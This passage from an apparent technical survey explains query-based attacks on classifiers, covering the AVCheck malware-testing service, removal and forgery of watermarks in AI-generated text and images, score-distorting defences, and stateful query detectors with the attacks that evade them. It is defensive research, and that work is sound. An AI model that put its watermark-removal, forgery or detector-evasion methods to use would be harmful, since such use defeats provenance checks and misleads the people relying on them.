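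The clearest evidence that criminals use a classifier's answers comes from malware. AVCheck was a website where malware writers could test a program against many antivirus products before releasing it. SecurityWeek's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* explains that they could then deploy the versions that no product detected. The Record reported that Dutch police called AVCheck one of the largest services of its kind.

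On 27 May 2025, US authorities working with Dutch and Finnish police seized AVCheck's domain and three others, according to The Hacker News (2025). The other three were linked to "crypting", which uses software to disguise malware. The US Justice Department said criminals used the two kinds of service together to make malware undetectable. A malware writer could disguise a program, use AVCheck to see which products still caught it, and disguise it again.

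This amounts to a label-only search, with a yes or no from each antivirus product. This doesn't prove that criminals run anything like HopSkipJump, since malware writers may choose their changes by hand. Antivirus products also look for known fragments of malicious code, so malware that gets past them hasn't necessarily fooled a machine-learning classifier. But criminals evidently valued the answers enough to support a large service that supplied them. If such a service runs its own copies of the antivirus products, their makers may never see the queries.

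## Watermark detectors open to the public

Several AI companies now hide a watermark in the text, pictures and sound that their models generate. A watermark detector is a classifier that sorts inputs into marked and unmarked. Most services prefer to reveal little about their classifiers, but a watermark detector is only useful to the public if the public can query it, which gives attackers the same access.

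### What a detector computes

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and often has several acceptable choices. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that an ordinary model picks among them using random numbers, while a watermarked model computes those numbers from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone with the key can later recompute the numbers and check whether the words fit them.

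In one simple scheme, the key and the preceding words determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green" at each step, and the model favours green tokens. The detector counts the green tokens in a text and calculates a p-value, the probability that an unmarked text of the same length would contain at least as many. An unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green ones on average, and only about one such text in a thousand contains 70 or more. The detector reports a watermark when the p-value falls below a threshold such as 0.001.

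Another scheme, Gumbel-max, uses the key to give every candidate token a number r between 0 and 1. The model then picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the probability it assigned to that token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token's chance of being picked is still p. The detector adds up −log(1 − r) for the tokens in a text. The average per token is 1 in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

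For images, Google's SynthID uses two neural networks. One changes the pixels slightly, and the other computes a score that the detector compares with a threshold.

Attackers can remove a watermark so that the detector misses it, for example to hide that a chatbot wrote an essay. They can also forge one so that the detector reports a watermark the provider never put there, for example to blame the provider for a defamatory text. Removal resembles an untargeted attack, since almost any thorough rewrite weakens the watermark, while forgery is more like a targeted attack because few texts fit the watermark key by chance.

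### Copy-protection marks in the 1990s

Engineers faced this problem when they planned to build watermark detectors into disc players to block illegal copies. Anyone who owned such a player could have tested as many inputs as they liked. In 1998, Jean-Paul Linnartz and Marten van Dijk analysed how much an attacker learns from repeated yes-or-no answers, which is at most one bit per trial. That year, they and Ton Kalker also showed how to use the answers to reconstruct the hidden pattern.

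The detectors they studied were linear classifiers, which multiplied each pixel by a secret weight and compared the sum with a threshold. The attacker degrades a marked picture until it is close to the boundary, then finds how far each pixel has to change before the detector stops detecting the mark. As in the three-weight example, these distances give the relative sizes of the weights, which here are the hidden pattern. The number of trials grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. An attacker who knows the pattern can subtract it from a marked picture or add it to an unmarked one. Lowd and Meek used much the same search on spam filters seven years later.

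In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and electronics companies, invited the public to break its proposed protections for recorded music, including four watermarks. Contestants could upload a clip and learn whether their attack had worked. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton produced clips that passed this check for all four watermarks. The organizers had also supplied one clip both with and without each mark, so the team could study the mark by comparing the two versions. This comparison probably helped them more than the yes-or-no answers did.

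### What each kind of answer adds

Providers have usually kept text watermark detectors private because they assumed public access would make attacks easy. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier it makes them in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*. To test watermark removal, they used 1,000 watermarked answers, averaging about 360 tokens, that the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote in response to questions. To test forgery, they used 1,000 answers written by people. The detector's threshold was a p-value of 0.001.

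The attacker could have another model rephrase the whole text or could replace up to 10% of the words. What the detector returned determined how the attacker proceeded:

- With no access, the attacker rephrased or edited blindly.
- With a yes or no, the attacker tried increasingly free rephrasings, or changed one random word at a time, and stopped when the mark disappeared. Each candidate took one query.
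- With full access, the attacker saw a score for every token. They could replace the words that contributed most to the mark, or steer the rephrasing towards low-scoring tokens. For forgery, they did the reverse.

The table shows the range of success rates over four watermarks, a one-key and a two-key version of both Gumbel-max and the green-list scheme.

| Attack | No access | Yes or no | Full access |
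|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70–95% | 81–99% | 99.5–100% |
| Removal by word edits | 1.5–34% | 1.6–40% | 16–99% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0–0.4% | 0.3–1.1% | 6–79% |
| Forgery by word edits | 0.1–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% | 1.3–56% |

Access to the detector's yes-or-no answers made watermark removal somewhat more successful and let the attacker change less of the text. The average distortion from rephrasing fell from 0.054 to 0.046, where 0 means unchanged text, because the attacker could stop as soon as the watermark was gone. But rephrasing already removed most watermarks without access to the detector, so keeping the detector private gives little protection against removal.

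Forgery depends much more on access. When the detector gave only yes-or-no answers, forgery succeeded about as often as chance would predict. But if one unmarked text in a thousand tests positive, an attacker who keeps submitting new rephrasings should succeed after roughly 1,000 queries. A provider can slow this down by limiting queries or setting a threshold that produces fewer false positives.

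The yes-or-no attacks also used the detector's answer only to decide when to stop. The 1990s attack showed that an attacker close to the boundary can use such answers to learn which changes matter. This would be harder with text, because a token's score depends on the few tokens before it, so what the attacker learns in one sentence rarely applies to another. The simple yes-or-no attacks in the study seldom forged a mark, but a better search might do so more often.

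Milis and colleagues also considered a detector that returns the p-value of the whole text. An attacker who knows the scheme can convert the p-value back into a total score. The attacker can then find a token's score by submitting the text with and without it and subtracting the two totals. This estimate is noisy for a token in the middle of the text, because removing it changes the scores of the next few tokens, but it is exact when the attacker builds a text by adding tokens at the end. A p-value therefore reveals nearly as much as the token scores do, although the attacker needs at least twice as many queries.

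### Publishing half of the key

Hartung and Girod proposed in 1997 that the owner of a video watermark could publish only part of its key. Milis and colleagues apply this idea to text. The language model watermarks a random half of the tokens with a public key and the rest with a private key. Anyone can test for the public half of the mark, while the provider tests both halves together.

The provider can also check for tampering by comparing the total scores from the public and private keys, which are similar in an untouched text. An attacker guided by the public detector changes the public score much more than the private one. To test whether the gap is suspicious, the provider takes the difference between the two scores at each token, randomly flips the signs of these differences 50,000 times, and counts how often the total is as extreme as the real one.

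In the table, "full access" means access to the token scores for the public key. The "careful" attacker knows about the tampering test and stops before the gap becomes too large.

| Attack | Fools the public detector | Also fools the provider's detector | Also passes the tampering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing, no access | 92.3% | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Removal, 10% of words edited, full access | 99.8% | 79.3% | 32.4% |
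| Removal, 20% of words edited, full access | 99.9% | 99.2% | 2.9% |
| Forgery, 20% of words edited, full access | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| Forgery, 20% of words edited, careful | 99.9% | 69.8% | 44.7% |

The split between the public detector and the provider's works well against attackers who rely only on the public one. Even a yes-or-no answer from it can mislead them into stopping too early. Attackers who got only that answer could edit up to 40% of the words but stopped once the public mark disappeared. They fooled the public detector on 99.1% of texts and the provider's on only 10.4%. Editing blindly up to the limit fooled the provider's detector on 77.0%.

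The careful attacker is a more serious problem, since nearly half of their forgeries passed every test. The split also protects the provider more than the reader, because the provider may be able to prove later that a text was forged, while a reader who has only the public detector will find a watermark in nearly every forgery made with full access. Honest users also lose some accuracy, since the public detector missed 9.0% of unaltered watermarked texts, compared with 1.7% for the provider's detector.

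### Who can query a detector today

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google DeepMind prepared its image watermark for attack. They consider attackers who try to remove or forge the watermark, alter the message it carries, copy the detector or extract its secret keys. They also warn that attacks are much easier for someone who has the same picture with and without the watermark, as Felten's team had with music.

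Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make query-based attacks take too many resources to run at scale. They train the detector to resist some attacks and suggest limiting how many queries it answers per second. They also explore comparing each picture with stored fingerprints of images generated by Google's models, so that a forger would have to match a fingerprint as well as fake the watermark.

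When their paper appeared, only trusted testers could use the detector, but Google opened it to everyone in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that anyone who signs in can check images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. The service returns "detected" or "not detected" without a score. For video and audio it also shows which segments carry the mark, so an attacker can learn more from one query than a single yes or no.

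Google sets daily limits, bans bulk checks by software and keeps a fingerprint of each upload for 24 hours. If that fingerprint survives small changes to a file, it could help Google notice someone submitting many versions of the same picture. In May, OpenAI announced a public tool for checking its own images. In July, it added audio and went further than Google by giving other companies' software access to the tool (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

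Text detectors are less open. OpenAI limits access to researchers at first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published in October 2026. Anthropic said in August that it would soon offer a detection service for software developers. Freshfields, a law firm, says the European Union's code of practice on marking AI content requires providers to offer a detection tool that is in principle free. But PLMJ, another law firm, says the code restricts watermark detection in free-form text to specialists because detection is less reliable there. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of unedited, watermarked 200-token passages.

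### Checking a text without revealing it

*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for users whose texts are too confidential to send to a provider. The user disguises each token, together with the few tokens before it, using a random number. The detection service applies its secret key to the disguised values and returns the results with a proof that it used the right key. The user then removes the disguise, sees which tokens are green and counts them. The service learns only how many values it processed.

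The method detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones. But the same privacy prevents the service from comparing the contents of the values customers submit, so it can't distinguish an attacker submitting 500 versions of one text from someone checking 500 unrelated texts of the same length. The service can still limit how many values each customer submits.

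The user also learns the colour of every token, and this kind of detail made forgery possible in Milis and colleagues' tests. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this danger. Without knowing the key, they used a detector's answers to build texts that tested positive, and the method worked on all three green-list detectors they tried. They consider a positive result evidence of a text's origin only if nobody built the text this way.

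### A decision, a score or the whole detector

Releasing a whole detector is also hard to undo. Gowal and colleagues point out that a company can update its detector at any time, but the detector must still recognize the old mark in pictures already in circulation. If a secret leaks, attackers can keep forging that version of the mark. Anyone who runs a released detector on their own computer can make unlimited queries without the provider seeing them.

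A p-value helps honest users judge how strong the evidence is, but releasing it without strict query limits is almost as risky as releasing the token scores. For text, a yes-or-no answer seems reasonable to publish, since attackers hardly need it to remove a watermark, and forging one is slow without more information.

The case for publishing a detector's yes-or-no answer is weaker for images, which Milis and colleagues didn't test. The RayS attack needed a median of 328 yes-or-no answers to fool an ordinary image classifier within a small perturbation budget. A detector trained to resist attack should take more. With a limit of ten checks a day, 328 queries would take one account about a month, but an attacker with 30 accounts could finish in two days.

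## Defences that change the returned scores

Score-based attacks rely on the returned margin shrinking as the input gets closer to a mistake. A company that still wants to return scores can disrupt this relationship by adding random noise or by distorting the scores according to a fixed rule. Most of these defences can be added to a trained classifier and take little extra computing time. They leave most of the adversarial examples in place, so their value depends on how easily an attacker can recover the real scores or do without them.

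### Adding noise to the input

Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, reported that a little random noise in the input disrupts most query attacks. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analysed the same idea, which they called RND. The service adds νv to each input before classifying it, where v is a fresh draw from a normal distribution and ν sets the size of the noise. An attacker who tests a step μu then sees

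f(x + μu + νv₁) − f(x + νv₂)

instead of f(x + μu) − f(x). How much this hurts the attacker depends mainly on the ratio ν/μ.

Suppose the three-weight service uses ν = 0.02. The noise in the three coordinates shifts the margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.02 × √5.25, or about 0.046. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.01 lowers the real margin by 0.02, but the difference between two noisy answers has a standard deviation of about 0.065, so the attacker sees the margin fall only about 62% of the time.

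The attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the sum of n errors has variance nσ², and their average has variance nσ²/n² = σ²/n. The standard deviation therefore falls from σ to σ/√n. Averaging 100 answers at each of the two points takes 200 queries instead of two, but it reduces the standard deviation of the noise in the difference from 0.065 to 0.0065, and the attacker then gets the direction right 99.9% of the time.

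A larger test step also helps the attacker. Lowering the first coordinate by 0.1 changes the margin by 0.2, which is just as easy to detect with only two queries. Qin and colleagues found that NES failed on almost no CIFAR-10 images when μ and ν were both 0.01. But larger steps make the slope estimate less accurate, and raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate on ImageNet from 5.1% to 22.8%.

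Qin and colleagues also tested averaging, with ν = 0.02. When they gave the attacker ten times as many queries so that it could average ten answers, the failure rate of NES on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.4% to 34.2%. With a fixed limit of 10,000 queries on ImageNet, averaging made NES slightly worse because it left fewer steps, but it cut Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%.

Averaging can't fully defeat the noise, because even an unlimited number of answers reveals only the average score of inputs close to the original, not the score of the original itself. That average may still be enough for an attacker. The theory behind RND is also weaker than it looks. As *Dashed Line Defense* points out, the theory gives an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs, whereas a defender wants to know the minimum.

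RND also lowers accuracy, because the service classifies the noisy input. With ν = 0.02, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ResNet-50. When Qin and colleagues trained the classifier further on noisy images, they could raise ν to 0.05 and still get 92.4% and 71.2%.

A service can also try to clean the input. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains small networks, called purifiers, to turn adversarial images back into the originals. With a single fixed purifier, accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2,500 queries of Square Attack was 2.1%, compared with 0.9% without a defence. A fixed purifier helps so little because the attacker can treat it and the classifier as one system and search for inputs that get past both. PuriDefense instead cuts each image into patches and sends each patch to a randomly chosen purifier. This raised accuracy under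 the same attack to 67.8% and took about as much computation as one purifier, but accuracy on ordinary images fell from 94.8% to 84.1%.

### Reversing the slope

Noise makes the scores unreliable but doesn't point the attacker in a wrong direction. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a defence, AAA, that does. It divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the slope within each one. In its linear version, the service replaces a real margin L with

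D(L) = 2τ⌊L/τ⌋ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With τ = 6, the three-weight classifier's margin of 1.5 at (1, 1, 1) becomes 4.5. Lowering the first coordinate to 0.9 lowers the real margin to 1.3 but raises the returned one to 4.7, so an attacker following the usual rule rejects a good change.

AAA is designed to keep the top score accurate while falsifying the margin. This is possible with many classes but not with two, where the top score determines the margin. For example, a top score of 0.82 is compatible with a margin of 4.5 if at least 20 other classes share the remaining 0.18. The service searches for suitable logits in 100 small optimization steps, which takes little compute because it doesn't rerun the network.

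AAA kept a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at 80.6% after 2,500 queries of Square Attack with ε = 8/255. Training on adversarial examples, the best earlier defence, kept it at 67.4%.

But an attacker who knows about AAA can reverse the acceptance rule and keep changes that *raise* the returned margin. For example, if the real margin starts at 8, the returned margin starts at 10 and rises towards 12 as the real margin falls towards 6. When the real margin crosses into the next interval, the returned margin drops to about 0. The attacker has to switch back to the ordinary rule to accept this drop, then reverse the rule again until the label changes.

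Chen and colleagues therefore offered a second version, in which the returned margin follows a sine wave around the real one. With the standard settings, as the real margin falls from 6 to 0, the returned margin falls to about 0.2, rises to about 5.8, and then falls again. An ordinary attack gets stuck at the first low point, where the real margin is about 4.3. An attacker who changes direction whenever progress stops can get past this point by raising the returned margin to its peak and then lowering it again.

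Two papers from 2026 report success with this attack. *Random Logit Scaling* calls it the Pendulum attack and tests it on a CIFAR-10 network defended with the sine version. Square Attack alone succeeded on 45.8% of images, compared with 81.4% when it changed direction after ten failed attempts, but the average number of queries per successful attack rose from 115 to 2,946.

### Breaking the curve into pieces

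*Dashed Line Defense*, from February 2026, argues that any smooth stretch of the curve gives the attacker a reliable direction, whether up or down. Its own defence, also called Dashed Line Defense, therefore jumps between two lines, one rising with the real margin and one falling. If b = τ⌊L/τ⌋ is the bottom of the interval and h is a number between 0 and 1, the lines are:

- upper line: b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)
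- lower line: b + hτ − h(L − b)

In the main test, τ is 6 and h is 0.3. The defence cuts each interval into 50 narrow strips, which alternate between the upper and lower lines. The table shows what happens when the attacker lowers the first coordinate of (1, 1, 1).

| First coordinate | Real margin | Returned by AAA (linear) | Returned by Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.85 (upper line) |
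| 0.95 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 1.38 (lower line) |
| 0.90 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 2.71 (upper line) |
| 0.80 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.47 (lower line) |

An attacker who reaches 0.95 sees a large improvement and accepts it. From there, every further step toward the boundary returns a margin above 1.38, so the attack stalls unless one large step changes the label. Reversing the acceptance rule doesn't help, because the attacker would then accept 2.71 but also 2.85, which is further from the boundary.

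*Dashed Line Defense* proves an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success against a version of the defence that picks the line at random, using the upper one with probability p. If each step changes the real margin by less than s and the attacker follows the ordinary rule, this chance is at most p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, even with unlimited queries. With p = 0.5 and τ = 6, the limit is 1 in 2,048 for s = 0.5, but 1 in 4 for s = 2. The guarantee is therefore much weaker against attacks that make large changes, as Square Attack does early on.

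The random version is weak because an attacker can repeat a query until two different answers appear and keep the larger one, which must come from the upper line. *Dashed Line Defense* says this takes five queries on average when p = 0.5, but the correct average is three, since the first query shows one answer and it takes two more on average to see the other. Because of this weakness, the paper recommends the fixed version.

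However, the fixed version has a more serious weakness, because an attacker who knows τ and h can recover the real margin. The upper line always returns more than b + hτ and the lower line never does, so the attacker can tell which line produced an answer and calculate the real margin from it. In the table, 2.85 is above 1.8, so the real margin is (2.85 − 1.8)/0.7 = 1.5, while 1.38 is below 1.8, which gives (1.8 − 1.38)/0.3 = 1.4. This takes no extra queries, provided the service returns enough digits. The company can keep the settings secret, but the returned margin always approaches hτ just before the label changes, which gives the attacker a way to start estimating them.

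### The 2026 comparison

*Dashed Line Defense* compared the three defences on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, that the undefended networks classified correctly. The attacker used Square Attack with ε = 0.05 and up to 2,500 queries, and tried four rules for accepting changes. "Standard" is Square Attack's ordinary rule. "Random" accepts half of the changes that are worse for the attacker, and "annealing" accepts such changes less often as the search continues. "Reversal" switches direction after 23 failures in a row. The table shows the percentage of images that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly.

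| Rule | No defence | RND, ν = 0.01 | RND, ν = 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6 | 46.4 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Random | 36.4 | 52.8 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Annealing | 58.1 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |
| Reversal | 5.9 | 55.5 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Worst for the defender | 1.6 | 46.4 | 53.1 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 60.9 |

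Of the defences, AAA's linear version looks best under the standard attack but is the worst once the attacker can reverse direction. Dashed Line had the best worst-case result on two other networks as well, 66.3% on RegNet-Y and 81.4% on MaxViT-T.

The 60.9% is probably too favourable, because none of the four rules undoes the formula. Annealing, the rule that worked best against Dashed Line, is a poor attack in general and left 58.1% of images correct even with no defence. Dashed Line blocked these four rules in the test, but an attacker who recovers the real margin could run the standard attack, which left only 1.6% correct. The figures for RND are also too favourable, because the test didn't include averaging.

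### Multiplying the logits by a random number

*Random Logit Scaling*, published in July 2026, multiplies all the logits by a random positive number, drawn anew for each query from a range such as 0.5 to 10. The classes stay in the same order, so the label doesn't change. The defence adds one multiplication per class.

The three-weight classifier's margin of 1.5 could be returned as anything from 0.75 to 15. If the attacker happens to see 0.75, later improvements can look worse. For example, an input with a real margin of 1.0 returns less than 0.75 only when the multiplier m is below 0.75, which happens in about 2.6% of queries.

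The main adaptive attack in *Random Logit Scaling* is averaging. The table shows how often Square Attack succeeded on a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.05, by the number of answers it averaged for each input. The last column comes from a separate run on 1,000 images instead of 2,000.

| Defence | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 82.7% | 83.7% |
| RND, ν = 0.02 | 57.0% | 74.2% | 84.9% |
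| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 73.2% |

Random scaling holds up better than RND, but its advantage shrinks as the attacker averages more answers. With 100 answers per input (last column), the attack succeeded on almost three quarters of the images, and the successful attacks averaged only about 2,000 queries. *Random Logit Scaling* takes the defence to be genuinely robust because the success rate without averaging hardly rose between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, but the results with averaging suggest otherwise.

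When there are three or more classes, the attacker may not need to average. Suppose the logits are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Whatever m is, the gap between cat and dog is half the gap between cat and fox, and the attacker can calculate this ratio from the logarithms of the returned scores. If a change to the image lowers the cat logit to 2.8, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.44, which the attacker can see from a single answer. The attacker can therefore search for a lower ratio instead of a lower margin. The experiments in *Random Logit Scaling* didn't test this. If the service rounds its scores, a very large m would hide the ratio, because nearly every answer would be 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest. The service would then in effect be returning only a label.

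### Pointing the gradient in a wrong direction

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, published in October, avoid both randomness and a fixed curve. For each query, their defence computes how the real margin depends on the input. It then looks for false scores whose margin would appear to depend on the input in a different way. If f is the real margin and f̃ the false one, it tries to minimise

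⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩

which is large when the two gradients point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The defence keeps the top label and limits how far the scores may move. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so it uses an approximation.

Javeri and colleagues allowed attackers 1,000 queries per image. On a CIFAR-10 network with ε = 0.05, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7%, while AAA's sine version cut it to 43.4% and random scaling to 47.3%. AAA did better than Gradient Confusion on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, where Square Attack's success rates were 26.7% and 33.8% respectively.

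They then tried two adaptive attacks on the transformer. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Defence | Averaging 10 answers | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA (sine) | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Gradient Confusion gives identical queries identical answers, so averaging only wastes nine tenths of the query budget. The ordinary Square Attack did better than both adaptive attacks, so its 33.8% is the fairest figure for the defence. By that figure, Gradient Confusion has only a small lead over random scaling, at 36.2%. Averaging targets random defences and Pendulum targets AAA, so neither result shows how Gradient Confusion would fare against an attack designed for it.

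It is also unclear why the defence works. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the false gradient averaged 25 to 28 degrees from the real one. An attacker whose steps are 27 degrees off the real gradient still moves downhill at 89% of the full rate, and NES succeeds with estimates that are almost perpendicular to the gradient. Successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network averaged 11 queries, which suggests that Square Attack either succeeded with its first few large changes or got stuck. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't prove what causes the protection.

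Gradient Confusion takes more computing than the other score-changing defences because the service has to compute gradients for every query. To save time on ImageNet, it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores. Javeri and colleagues say the defence adds about 15% to the time per query. This seems low, since computing a gradient usually takes at least as long as classifying the image.

### What honest users receive

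Honest customers get the same false scores as attackers. At (1, 1, 1), the three-weight classifier's real score for A is 0.82, and at (0.95, 1, 1) it is 0.80. Dashed Line would return 0.95 and 0.80. If A meant "forbidden", a website that blocked everything scoring above 0.9 would block the first input and allow the second, although their real scores differ by only 0.02. With random scaling, a customer who sent the same input twice could get 0.68 and then 1.00.

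AAA does less harm to customers who need only the top score. In a test in *Random Logit Scaling*, the sine version lowered a CIFAR-10 network's calibration error from 0.027 to 0.022. But AAA gives false information to anyone who relies on the gap between the top two classes, for example to find unfamiliar images that a person should check. Because it reverses small differences in this gap, an auditor comparing scores for posts in two dialects could even measure a bias in the wrong direction.

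Javeri and colleagues measured how much each defence changed the classifier's scores for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On average, Gradient Confusion moved about 29% of the total probability from some classes to others, compared with 17% for random scaling, 14% for AAA and 6% for RND. The 29% exceeds the 25% limit they set for the optimization, perhaps because the defence rescales the scores afterwards.

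### Attackers who ignore the scores

AAA, Dashed Line, random scaling and Gradient Confusion all preserve the label, so the decision boundary doesn't move. They therefore don't stop label-only attacks such as HopSkipJump and RayS, which receive the same labels as before. At best, these defences reduce a score-based attacker to a label-only one, as withholding the scores would.

Defences that randomly change the input can also change the label, so they give some protection against attacks that use only the label. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy after 2,500 queries of the Boundary Attack was 60.0% without a defence and 82.9% with PuriDefense.

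Untargeted label-only attacks on ordinary image networks no longer need thousands of queries. Chen and colleagues argued in 2022 that label-only attacks matter less because they need that many, and *Random Logit Scaling* still made this argument in 2026. With the same ε as in the Dashed Line test, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of photographs within 1,000 queries. DPAttack was tested on ResNet-50, a smaller network related to WideResNet-50, but Dashed Line would probably not keep its 60.9% accuracy against such an attack.

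False scores may still slow an attacker who needs one particular wrong class, because targeted label-only attacks take many queries. But that attacker may be able to start from a substitute model. Qin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both excluded attacks that use substitutes from their tests, arguing that attackers rarely have the target's training data. For photographs of everyday objects, though, attackers can download dozens of suitable networks, and an adversarial example that transfers on the first try requires no scores from the target.

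## Defences that remember earlier queries

An attacker who searches for a mistake has to send many versions of the same input. A service can look for this pattern by recording queries and comparing each new one with earlier ones. Researchers call this stateful detection. It works well against attackers who don't expect it, but those who do have got past most of the published designs.

### Rate limits and extra accounts

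The simplest defence limits the number of queries per account, regardless of what the queries contain. An attacker can get around this limit by spreading the queries over several accounts, as with the daily limits on watermark checks.

Blocking network addresses has the same weakness. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker controls many accounts and addresses and switches whenever the service blocks one. It cites studies of online services in which attackers did this with large numbers of fake accounts. A rate limit therefore works only as well as the service controls who can open an account, though penalties for forbidden uploads make losing each account worse for the attacker.

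A rate limit treats a customer who checks 10,000 different photographs the same as an attacker who sends 10,000 versions of one photograph. To tell them apart, the service has to look at what the queries contain.

### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, break a stateful detector into parts that work in this order:

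1. Extract features from the query, meaning a short description that stays nearly the same when the input changes slightly.
2. Compare the features with those of earlier queries, and add them to the store.
3. If they are too close to a stored entry, reject the query or ban the account. Otherwise, pass the query to the classifier and return its answer.

Suppose the three-weight service used the inputs themselves as features and rejected any query within 0.2 of an earlier one. An attacker who measures slopes starts with (1, 1, 1) and then tries (1.1, 1, 1), which is 0.1 away. The service rejects the second query, so the attacker learns nothing about the first weight. An honest customer who sends (1, 1, 1), (3, 0, 2) and (−1, 4, 1) still gets an answer to all three.

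Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first detector of this kind for image classifiers. A neural network extracts features from each query, and the detector stores them separately for each account. It bans the account if a new query's average distance to the 50 closest stored queries is too small. A customer can therefore upload the same photograph twice without being banned, but an attacker can also make about 50 queries from each account before it is banned.

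That makes the detector easy to defeat with multiple accounts. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues needed two accounts for a typical Square Attack, 14 for the Boundary Attack and 21 for HopSkipJump. Each total includes one account used to learn how the detector worked.

### One store for all accounts

Blacklight compares each query with earlier ones from every account, so opening new accounts doesn't help an attacker. It also rejects suspicious queries instead of banning the sender, which makes a false alarm less harmful.

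Blacklight reduces each image to a fingerprint so that it can compare millions of images quickly. It first rounds the pixel values down to steps of 50. It then slides a window along the row of values and computes a hash of each window, a code that changes completely if any value in the window changes. It keeps 50 hashes as the fingerprint and rejects a query that shares more than 25 with any earlier one. It includes a secret random value in every hash so that an attacker can't compute the fingerprint in advance.

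A tiny image might have the pixel values 120, 130, 60, 210, 33, 90 and 170. Dividing each by 50 and rounding down gives 2, 2, 1, 4, 0, 1 and 3, and sliding a window of three along these gives 221, 214, 140, 401 and 013. Raising every pixel by 5 leaves all five windows unchanged. Raising only the second pixel, to 155, changes the first two windows but not the other three.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight with five attacks on four image datasets. It usually detected an attack within seven queries, though detecting the Boundary Attack took between 19 and 48. When the service rejected every query that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, attackers who kept going after each detection succeeded 78% to 100% of the time against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector, which flagged less than 2% of their queries.

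PIHA (2023) also uses a shared store, but its features depend more on what the picture looks like. It blurs the image, divides it into blocks of 7 by 7 pixels and records how the colour varies from block to block.

### Learning from the rejections

The first attackers who tried to evade these detectors rotated, shifted or zoomed each query at random. This rarely worked, because changes large enough to hide the similarity between queries also degraded the information the attackers got from the classifier's answers.

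Feng and colleagues found a better way to evade these defences, called OARS. A detector that accepts or rejects queries is itself a classifier with a decision boundary, and an attacker can learn about that boundary from each rejection. The attacker can work out how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, then run an ordinary attack with queries spaced just far enough apart. If the service still rejects a query, the attacker replaces it with another.

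Only the final input has to stay within the perturbation budget, so the queries that lead to it can be much further from the original. Li and colleagues had argued that evading this kind of defence was close to impossible, but they assumed that all the queries would resemble the original and therefore each other.

The table shows success rates on 100 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 100,000 queries. The NES and HopSkipJump attacks were targeted. SurFree is a label-only attack that searches random directions without estimating a gradient.

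| Attack | Blacklight, ordinary attack | Blacklight, OARS | PIHA, ordinary attack | PIHA, OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 100% | 14% | 92% |
| Square Attack | 0% | 84% | 28% | 87% |
| SurFree | 0% | 93% | 0% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 50% | 0% | 91% |
| Boundary Attack | 0% | 38% | 0% | 46% |

The best attack had a success rate of at least 99% against each detector on every image collection tested, although the Boundary Attack gained much less on ImageNet. When Square Attack got past Blacklight, it used an average of only 173 queries. Feng and colleagues estimated the largest extra cost at about $18 per image, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

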